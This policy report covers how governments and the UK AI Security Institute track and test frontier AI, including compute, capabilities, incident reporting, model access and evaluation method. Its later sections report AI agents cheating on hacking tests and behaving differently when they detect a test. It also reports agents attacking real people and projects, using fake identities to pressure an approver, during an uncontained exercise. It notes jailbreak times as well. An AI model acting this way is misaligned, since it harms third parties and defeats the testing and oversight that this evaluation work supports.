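An earlier Epoch AI estimate put growth in global AI compute capacity at 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1, according to the summary in *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). The interval is wide, corresponding to doubling times of 5.9 to 8.4 months. This estimate is higher than the newer one partly because it starts earlier and so includes the surge of 2023.

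The choice of what to measure matters too. Epoch AI also tracks the capacity of the largest single data centre, which has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That figure is a better guide to how large a model one company can train in one place, while total chip capacity is a better guide to how much AI the world can run. Neither measures what AI systems can do, and developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computing power, so a government that tracked only chips would miss part of the progress.

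### Capabilities and the Frontier AI Trends Report

In December 2025, the British institute, AISI, published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public overview of two years of testing. According to the government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the report is meant to "cut through hype and misinformation". AISI had tested more than 30 advanced systems since November 2023. Its staff used automatically marked questions, long written tasks such as laboratory instructions, simulated computer networks, attacks by experts and trials with human volunteers. They usually ran each task ten times per model. AISI did not name the models because it wanted to show trends rather than rank companies.

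| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on software tasks that take a person an hour or more | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Success on hacking tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% in late 2023 | 50% |
| Length of hacking task that models complete half the time | Under 10 minutes in early 2023 | Over an hour |
| Success on 11 tests of skills needed for self-replication | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% |
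| Score on open-ended biology questions, compared with PhD-level experts | 40% below in 2022 | 60% above |

These gains are large, but some figures are easy to misread. Experts scored only 38% on the biology questions, so a model that did 60% better scored about 61%. The self-replication tests were simplified versions of the real tasks. Models did best at the early steps, such as obtaining computing power and money, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there.

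In a trial with non-experts, AISI also found that those who used an advanced model to write instructions for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan, compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so if 20 out of 100 people succeeded with the internet alone, about 54 out of 100 would succeed with the model, not 4.7 times as many.

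AISI warned that its tests might not reflect performance in the real world, where cost, delays and other obstacles matter. It also thought it might be underestimating what models can do. When its engineers spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around one model, the model's success rate on hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. Deliberate underperformance could also lower scores. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs of it and found none, although a few models detected that they were being tested and behaved differently.

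A separate study by Lyptus Research found that the token budget, the amount of text a model may process during a test, can matter even more than the tools. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that raising the budget from two million to ten million tokens, or fragments of text, increased the length of hacking task OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. An institute that raised its budget between tests could therefore report a big jump in capability when models had barely improved. It needs to track the trend with a fixed budget and run separate tests with a larger one to estimate what a well-funded attacker could do.

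AISI's own estimates also show how quickly a trend can go out of date. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut this to 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports, and newer models then beat that projection too. Going from one-hour to eight-hour tasks takes three doublings, which would take 24 months at the first rate and 14 at the second. A government that relied on the first estimate would therefore have had about ten months less warning than it expected.

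The estimated trend depends on the starting year, so a longer history would not have settled it. Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 9.8 months counting from 2019, but 5.7 months counting from 2024. An institute should publish both a long and a short trend and say which one it uses for planning. AISI intended its overview to be the first of a regular series, which would let readers check old projections against new results.

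### How much AI research AI does

All these trends could speed up if AI systems do more of the work of improving AI. AISI already tests models on simplified research tasks, but these tests cannot show how much research a company has handed over to its models. Developers have little reason to describe this precisely, since they may want to impress investors with a high figure or avoid new rules with a low one.

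An institute could ask every leading developer for the same figures each quarter:

- the share of research computing power that AI agents direct;
- the share of experiments that AI designed and ran without a person's help;
- how long agents usually work before somebody checks the results;
- how long it takes to get from an idea to a tested result.

The last figure matters most because the others could rise without research getting any faster. For example, a company's models might write nearly all its code while its engineers used the time saved to look for mistakes. A better check would be to give similar research tasks to two groups of staff, one with the newest model and one without it, and compare the results. This would be expensive, so a yearly experiment alongside the quarterly figures is probably enough.

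### The gap between open-weight and closed models

A government can use the gap between open-weight and closed models to estimate how long it has before anyone can download abilities that only a few companies now control. In its 2025 overview, AISI put the gap at four to eight months, based on outside data. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives AISI's own results for hacking. Recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

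AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

AISI also tested whether the models could attack a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack had 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking when it came out. DeepSeek's model was therefore more than seven months behind the leaders on this test, which is outside AISI's headline range.

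The evidence indicates that the gap is narrowing, but not its exact size. AISI tested only two open-weight models, and the old and new ranges overlap. AISI gave the network test less weight because it had fewer networks than short tasks. It also noted that the results covered only hacking and that it had not tried hard to get the best performance from the open-weight models. The results also do not show how soon an open-weight model will match Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026.

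Price is another reason to track these models. One long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a weaker but much cheaper model can make many more attempts for the same money. Safeguards barely slowed the testers, since DeepSeek's model refused a few tasks but complied when they asked again.

A government should plan for the short end of the range. If a closed model becomes able to break into a common type of hospital software, hospitals may have four months to fix it before a freely available model can do the same. A country whose hospitals need a year to install an update would have to speed up updates first, because better monitoring won't lengthen the gap between closed and freely available models.

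### Safeguards over time

AISI measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden requests. It has found one for every system it has tested, but doing so now takes more effort for some systems. Of two leading systems released six months apart, experts needed ten minutes to break the first one's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to break the second's.

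That is about 40 times as long, but it applies to one of the best-defended subjects. An attack on the same model may succeed much sooner when the request is about something else. An institute should therefore publish a separate trend for each subject. It should also retest models with attacks published by others, because a beginner may need only a few minutes to copy a method that took an expert seven hours to invent.

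A government cannot assume that safeguards will get better as models do. When AISI compared models' general ability with their resistance to attack, ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The strength of a model's safeguards seemed to depend mostly on how much work its developer had put into them.

### Use and social effects

AISI has surveyed people about how they use AI. In a representative sample of 2,028 people in Britain, 33% had used it for emotional support or social contact in the past year, but only 8% did so every week and 4% every day. The yearly figure shows how widespread this use is, while the daily figure gives a better idea of how many people might become dependent.

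To learn about dependence, AISI's researchers also studied an online forum for users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. When the service broke down, posts rose to more than 30 times the usual rate, and many users described anxiety or trouble sleeping. People who post on such a forum are probably more attached to the service than the average user, so this shows the problem exists but not how common it is. The institute would need to follow a random sample of users for several months to find that out.

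Public software listings can show changes that surveys miss. AISI classified more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI agents to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let agents carry out transactions as well as read data. Nobody had checked whether the tools worked as described, and a listing does not show how many people use a tool. Banks could supply that information, and a central bank or financial regulator would be better placed than an AI safety institute to ask for it.

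AISI worked with researchers from Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT to test whether chatbots can change political opinions. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., *Science*, December 2025) describes three experiments with 76,977 participants in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. The researchers compared the ratings of participants who had discussed the issue with a model to those of a control group. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models made.

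Extra training in persuasion increased models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. These increases are relative, so a 51% increase would turn a 10-point shift in opinion into a shift of about 15 points. Tailoring the arguments to the participant had a much smaller effect, less than one point on average. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods shifted opinions by about 16 points on average.

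Larger models were also more persuasive, but special training mattered more than size. In the University of Oxford's announcement, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg said very small, widely available models could become as persuasive as huge commercial ones. A government therefore cannot monitor political persuasion by watching only the largest companies. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

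The participants had agreed to take part and had a reason to finish the conversation. In everyday life, people can ignore a chatbot that tries to change their minds, so a political campaign that used one could have a much smaller effect. But a campaign could reach millions of people cheaply, and even a shift of one point could decide a close election.

AISI's research on the 2024 general election gives some idea of how ordinary chatbot use affects voters. In a survey of nearly 2,500 voters, 32% of chatbot users said they had used AI to research election topics in the week before the vote, equivalent to about 13% of eligible voters. In separate trials, people who researched political issues with AI learned about as much as those who searched the internet, and neither group came to believe more misinformation. The chatbots in those trials were not set up to persuade anyone, however. An institute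 should repeat both these studies of ordinary use and the persuasion experiments, which measure what a hostile campaign could do.

### Incidents and near misses

Whittlestone and Clark suggested in 2021 that governments keep a national record of harm caused by AI, similar to the AI Incident Database. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits, launched that database in 2020. The database collects public reports, mostly from the news. The OECD runs a similar monitor that finds incidents by scanning news articles automatically.

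*AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards* (Wray, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which recorded 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. The total can rise without AI becoming more dangerous. If people used AI twice as much in 2025, for example, the number of incidents per hour of use fell. Journalists may also have become more interested in the subject. The total also counts a fatal accident the same as an embarrassing chatbot reply. An institute should therefore record how serious each incident was and, where it can, compare the total with a measure of use.

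News-based databases also miss what happens inside companies, which is a bigger gap. GovAI noted that the public had learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the AI companies themselves or the companies their agents had broken into.

Institutes can use the definition in the US guidance of October 2026. Hoefer explains that a "control incident" happens when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and in doing so gets around the limits its operator has set. It counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed. If an attacker tricked the agent into doing it, the event is classified differently. A "near miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

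Near misses are worth collecting because they are more common than disasters and can show which safeguard worked. Suppose an AI agent tries to copy a password from its test environment ten times in a month, and the same filter stops it every time. Nobody is harmed, but the company depends on that one filter. If the institute receives similar reports from three other companies, it can warn all four to add a second safeguard before the first fails.

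A useful report would answer a few standard questions:

- What was the system supposed to do, and what did it do?
- What stopped it, or why did nothing stop it?
- Who suffered harm, or who could have?
- When did the event happen, when did somebody notice, and when did the company report it?
- What has the company changed since?

Incident records need separate entries for when an incident happened, when the company noticed it and when the company reported it. Hoefer describes a false tip that an Anthropic model under test sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed it in late September and told the police in early October. A law requiring reports within 24 hours of discovery would have shortened only the delay between noticing the tip and telling the police. The longer delay occurred because the company didn't know what its model had done, and better logs and automatic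 alerts would address that.

Companies have a good reason to withhold details of what went wrong and what their engineers knew, because a report that helps other developers would also help anyone who wanted to sue or prosecute the company. GovAI suggests trying out "safe harbours", which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and honestly. The protection should not be so broad that victims lose their right to compensation. One option is to stop courts from using the report as evidence but let people prove the same facts in other ways. GovAI also wants developers to make it easier to trace an agent to whoever runs it, and authorities to check that companies have made the repairs they promised.

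Rules for large developers will still miss many cases. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, describe a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers used freely available models to power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread between devices. If a criminal released a similar worm, the models would run on the victims' machines or the attacker's, and the models' developer would have no record of it. An institute therefore needs to hear from hospitals, security firms and ordinary users as well as AI companies.

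### The British plans

British law imposes no general duty to report AI incidents. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, a report by the MPs of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed this as one of ten gaps in the country's rules.

A month earlier, on 12 October, the government had already announced that it would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*). It intended to do this through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities, and the wider rules around it. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were also working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. The same day, the AI minister told Parliament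 that the government would set up a specialist team for major incidents of this kind (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

On 19 October, the UK government proposed an amendment to the Bill to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that further regulations and a consultation with industry would follow. The House of Commons considered the House of Lords' changes on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

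Critics think the government is asking for too much power. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that the new clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so a law that applied only to British companies would miss most of the important incidents. But broad powers with few limits might make companies less willing to share information voluntarily. The later regulations could reduce this risk by stating which events companies must report and what officials may do with the reports.

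A cybersecurity law is a sensible place to start, because hacking by AI agents is the most urgent problem and Britain already has experts who deal with cyberattacks. It is less suitable for harms that may not involve an attack on any computer system, such as a false tip to the police or a chatbot that makes a lonely user more dependent. If the new rules leave such cases out, AISI could collect reports of them through a voluntary channel open to companies, professionals and the public, as its founding paper suggested in 2023.

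## Getting access to models and testing them

An institute can monitor much of AI from outside the companies, but it can't test a closed model before release unless the developer lets it. The terms of access also matter, because a team with a month and an unrestricted version of a model may find a danger that a team with a week and an ordinary chat window would miss.

### Kinds of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it and how long they have to test it.

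| Kind of access | What testers can do | What they can find out | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Use the product as a customer does | Whether safeguards hold against ordinary users | Refusals hide abilities, and usage limits may prevent enough tests |
| Version without safeguards | Ask for harmful help without refusals or filters | What a criminal could get if the safeguards failed | A tester could misuse or leak what the model produces |
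| Internal documents | Read about training data, safeguards and the company's own tests | Which risks the company overlooked and whether its claims hold up | Trade secrets could reach competitors |
| Model weights and internals | Examine the model's calculations and retrain it | Whether hidden abilities appear after retraining | Someone could steal or tamper with the model |

Testers who have only a customer's access can underestimate a model's dangerous abilities, because a refusal gets the same score as a failure. Suppose a model declines 90 out of 100 hacking tasks and completes the other ten. It scores 10%, but a criminal who got around the safeguards might get it to complete far more. Testers with a version that doesn't refuse can measure the model's ability directly. The model's written reasoning also helps, since it can show whether the model couldn't do a task or didn't try.

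A developer can keep a model's weights on its own computers and let testers see some of the internals through a restricted interface. For example, testers might see how likely the model was to choose each possible next word, and so notice that the model nearly gave a harmful answer. But a skilled outsider can use the same numbers to work out the model's size and design, which companies prefer to keep secret.

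AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while some evaluations last more than 20 working days. In a week, testers can run existing tests but have little time to design new ones for an unfamiliar ability or to repeat a test that went wrong.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that testers of a minor update may need only the model's answers and a little information. For a large jump in ability, they should also see some of the model's internals and substantial documentation. If the decision to release depends on the result, they may need full access to the internals, including the ability to retrain the model.

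### What companies agree to

Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised AISI early access before the Bletchley summit, but the promise did not work well at first. *Safety first?* (2024), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British institute, said that three of the four main developers had not given AISI the early access it requested to their latest models. When testers did get access, they could usually only send the model questions and read its answers.

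Access improved later that year. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists joint British and American pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December. AISI expanded its research partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began one with Microsoft in May 2026. By July 2026 it was also attacking the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. But The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's researchers still received no information about how the leading models were trained.

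Developers that give an institute access to their models get skilled help finding faults, and the institute sees the models before criminals do. AISI's specialists, for example, took about six hours to get past the safeguards of a new ChatGPT model and obtain hacking tips, then told OpenAI how they had done it. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that companies try to fix such faults and then report back.

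A good agreement would settle several points before testing starts:

- which version the testers will get, and how the company will tell them if it changes the model before release;
- the minimum number of working days;
- which safeguards the company will switch off;
- which of its own test results it will share;
- whether it may keep the institute's test questions;
- what the institute may publish, and how long the company has to correct factual errors;
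- when the company must reply about a serious fault.

The company also needs protection. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, records of which files testers opened, and reading rooms on the company's premises for the most sensitive documents. A named contact at the company can reduce the staff time each evaluation takes.

### The White House request in autumn 2026

The US government had already shown in June 2026 that it could cut off foreign access to American models. It blocked foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline days after unveiling them. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that two weeks later the government allowed Mythos 5 back for a small group of cybersecurity teams and infrastructure companies. By late July AISI was also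 testing Mythos 5. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework in early August for testing the hacking abilities of American models.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, which had relaxed safeguards and was open only to approved organisations, not including AISI. Kelly (2026) wrote in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release tests, and that similar American organisations had access. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad.

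Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report the next day.

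On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request. A day later, the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described the reversal as a softer American stance on international safety work. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites the Telegraph's report that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had privately lobbied for the change.

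Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's, but Mythos 5.1 had been in use for 40 days by then. Open-weight models may match a closed model's hacking abilities after only four months, so a 40-day delay would use up a third of the time available to prepare.

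AISI could still do some work while the request was in force, and on 28 September it published a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But good relations with Anthropic were not enough for it to keep its early access, because the US government also had to agree.

### Voluntary access or a legal right

Companies can refuse a voluntary test, so the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed that Britain require them to give AISI their models, training data and documentation as a condition of operating in the country. It pointed out that Britain is a market of nearly 70 million people, which few large companies would want to give up. It also wanted powers to block a release.

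A law of this kind would have done little to help AISI in September 2026. Mythos 5.1 was open only to American organisations, so Anthropic had no British sales of the model to lose. British law also can't cancel an American order. If the two governments gave opposite instructions, an American company would probably obey the American government, which has power over its headquarters, staff and computers. A smaller country would have even less influence than Britain, unless it acted with others, as EU members do.

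Legal duties can also make companies less cooperative. Under a voluntary agreement, a developer may switch off its filters for the testers and work with them to fix problems. If a law required only "access", the same developer could offer a week with the public version and claim to have complied. The law would need to specify the depth and length of access, perhaps using levels like those of Charnock and colleagues, and let the regulator update these requirements.

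The best remedy depends on why the institute lacks access:

| Reason for lack of access | Would a legal right help? | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|
| The company fears a bad result | Yes, if it sells in the country | Publish refusals; make tests a condition of government contracts |
| The company is in a hurry to release | Yes, if the law sets a minimum period | Standard terms agreed in advance |
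| The company's own government objects | Hardly | An agreement between the two governments |
| The company does not sell the model in the country | Hardly | Results from a partner institute |

A government can combine voluntary agreements with a legal minimum for companies that sell in its market. It should also negotiate with the countries where those companies are based. The June 2026 executive order allows the US government to vet models for up to 30 days before release. If that review takes the full 30 days and Britain's AISI has to wait until it ends, AISI will get the model on the same day as the public. To avoid this, the two governments would need to let their institutes test at the same time or set aside some of the 30 days for AISI.

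The AI Security Institute (AISI) has not itself asked for such powers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it said it did not want to impose requirements on developers and would rather help industry develop good practice that could later become formal standards.

### Dependence on the companies tested

Even with good terms, an institute depends on the companies it is checking. They supply the model, the facts about how they built it and usually the computers it runs on. If the test questions are sent to a developer's computers, the developer might keep the questions and train its next model to answer them, which would make later scores meaningless.

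AISI also partners on research with several companies it tests, and The New York Times reported that the institute shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. Outsiders can't tell whether an unpublished finding would help attackers or only embarrass a developer.

Some evidence suggests that AISI does not protect its partners' reputations. In its September test, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It has published equally unflattering results about Anthropic's models. But outsiders cannot compare these with the results it has kept private.

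An institute could make its dependence on the company easier to judge by adding a short statement to each result. The statement would list the model version, the test dates, the safeguards that were off, any request the company refused and any change to the text the company asked for. It would take an hour or two to write and would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to do more work that does not need early access to models. They suggest that it help British testing firms grow and that it research ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff. A smaller institute could reduce its dependence on early access by concentrating on open-weight models.

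### One evaluation from start to finish

The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a good example of how a test works. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model, and it published its results six days after Anthropic announced the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the test's design and numerical results.

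An evaluation starts with a threat specific enough to test, so it needs a narrower question than "Can this model hack?" AISI wanted to know, among other things, whether a model could take over a company's network by itself once someone had given it a way in.

The testers then need tasks that resemble the threat. AISI used puzzles in which the model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Each puzzle tests only one or a few of the skills that a real attack combines, so AISI also ran "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that it later used to test open-weight models.

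A human baseline helps officials understand a model's result. AISI's figure of 20 hours for a person to complete the full attack is an estimate. Estimating is much cheaper than paying several experts to carry out the attack, but the figure could be far from the true time. If an institute plans to base a public warning on a comparison with people, it should have at least a few experts try the task.

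A model's results vary between runs, so AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at the network, each with a limit of 100 million tokens. On the harder puzzles, each model had about five attempts with up to 50 million tokens. AISI has since released optstop, a free tool that continues testing where the results are uncertain and stops where more runs would add little.

The testers should choose the scoring rule before they see the results. AISI counted both how often a model completed a 32-step attack and how many steps it finished. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

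Both scores are useful. The average number of steps alone would not show that three attacks succeeded completely, and a count of complete attacks alone would not distinguish a model that failed at the last step from one that failed at the first.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If the attempts are independent, three successes out of ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. But an attacker can keep trying, and at a success rate of 30%, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success.

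Someone then has to review what the model did, because a score can be too high or too low. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes AISI's July 2026 check of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking puzzles. Each model broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of its 475 runs. If testers counted solutions found by cheating, they would overestimate the model's hacking skill and might not notice that it had ignored its instructions.

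Reviewers also look for misleading failures. Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came before the equipment, so the result does not show that the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment.

Finally, the institute reports to the developer. If the testers have broken a safeguard, they explain how, the developer repairs it and the testers try again. A dangerous ability is harder to remove, so the developer may have to limit who can use the model instead. Anthropic had already decided not to make Mythos Preview public.

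AISI also published the test's limitations. The simulated network had no security staff defending it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, poorly defended networks, but it could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones. It planned to add active defences to later tests. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that such progress was therefore not limited to one family of models.

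### Inspect

AISI runs many of its tests with Inspect, the free software it released in spring 2024. An Inspect test has three main parts. The dataset contains the tasks and, where possible, the correct answers. The solver controls how the model works on a task, including which tools it gets and how many tries it has. The scorer marks the result, either with a fixed rule or by having another AI model judge it.

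Suppose an institute wants to know how well models find flaws in hospital software. Its staff write 50 tasks, give the model a command line in a sealed-off computer and specify in Inspect what counts as a solution. When a new model comes out, they replace the old model's name with the new one and rerun the test. Inspect records the messages and actions in each run, so a reviewer can see how the model got its answer.

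AISI has since expanded Inspect with dozens of ready-made tests, released in November 2024, and a toolkit for isolating agents, released in August 2025. It also added Inspect Scout, which helps reviewers search long records for signs of cheating or a broken task. In June 2026, AISI published parts of the other software behind its evaluations as the Engineering Playbook.

Several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the industry standard if the government keeps supporting it. That would make it easier for institutes to repeat each other's tests and for small institutes to hire people who already know the software.

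A test can still be flawed when it uses a common tool. If a scorer marks correct answers as failures, everyone who reuses it will get the same wrong result. An institute should also keep some tasks private, because developers can train their models on published ones. It can still share the software and the method.

### What a clean result can prove

Many tests look for something that should never happen, such as an AI agent attacking a stranger's computer. A long series of tests without a failure is reassuring, but the failure rate could still be higher than people may expect.

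Let *p* be the chance that the model fails in one trial. If trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound, set this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Take logarithms of both sides. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives:

*p* ≈ −ln 0.05 / *n* = 2.996 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

| Trials without a failure | Exact upper bound | Estimate from 3/*n* |
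|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A model that completes 300 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of 1%. If customers use the model for 100,000 similar tasks a day, that could mean 1,000 failures a day. Testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to one in 10,000.

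This is affordable for short questions but not for long tasks. AISI paid about $85 for each attempt at its simulated network with Claude Opus. At that price, 300 attempts would cost about $25,500 and 30,000 would cost about $2.6 million. An institute that tests agents on long tasks will usually have to accept a loose upper bound and say so in its report.

The same calculation applies to dangerous abilities. A model that fails to complete an attack in ten attempts may still succeed about one time in four. A single success is much stronger evidence than ten failures because, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains, it establishes a lower bound on what the model can do.

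Trials are often less independent than they look. If testers run 30 tasks ten times each, they have 300 trials but only 30 different situations. A model that always fails in a rare situation can pass all 300 trials if none of the tasks includes that situation. If failures depend mostly on the situation, the upper bound on the failure rate after 300 passes is closer to 10% than to 1%.

### When a model recognises a test

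The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may be false if the model detects that it is being tested.

Suppose a model recognises nine out of ten trials as tests and always behaves well in them, but fails 5% of the time in the other trials and in real use. Only about 30 of the 300 trials then give any information about real use. The model has a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of passing all 30, in which case the testers would report an upper bound of 1% on a failure rate that is really 5%. If the model recognised every trial as a test, it would always pass, and running more trials would not help.

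Models can find many clues to where they are running. In April 2026 AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sealed-off environment on its research platform and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI and one of its operators, and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research.

Testers can make a test harder for the model to recognise by using tasks taken from real work and removing names and other clues. They can also read the model's reasoning for signs that it may have recognised the test, although the reasoning may omit some of what affects its behaviour. Neither method is certain to work, so an institute should compare its test results with records of how the model behaves after release. It needs the developer's help for this too, unless the model has open weights.

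### Why tests need containment

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times in total across seven models. The agents had internet access, and their developers' filters against misuse were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

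Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, which was in 43 runs, and the other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining five models had no such incident in their 44 runs. By the 3/*n* rule, their true rate could still be nearly 7%, even assuming all five behave alike. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

AISI had given the agent internet access to make the test realistic, because a human attacker would have it too. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. Some runs also had faulty instructions, which led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents sometimes behaved the same way even when the instructions were correct.

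Nobody was watching the runs as they happened. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems, and staff stopped the evaluation within about an hour. By then, some of the activity had been going on for up to three days.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the test, and gave bad reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model appeared to think nothing was real.

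A model that suspects it is in a test can therefore behave worse as well as better. This is dangerous if the test is connected to the outside world. Testers can't rely on the model to tell a test from the real world, so they need technical barriers that would stop an attack whatever the model believed.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its evaluation work about two months later. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during each run and a review of how it designs tests. Staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. The Australian government has also published guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*.

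Testing a contained agent without internet access can't show everything it could do online, and the agent may more easily recognise that its environment is artificial. One solution is to build convincing copies of the websites and people it might encounter. AISI used simulations for its September test of GPT-6 Astra. A new institute without the staff to build such simulations should leave the riskiest hacking tests to a partner.

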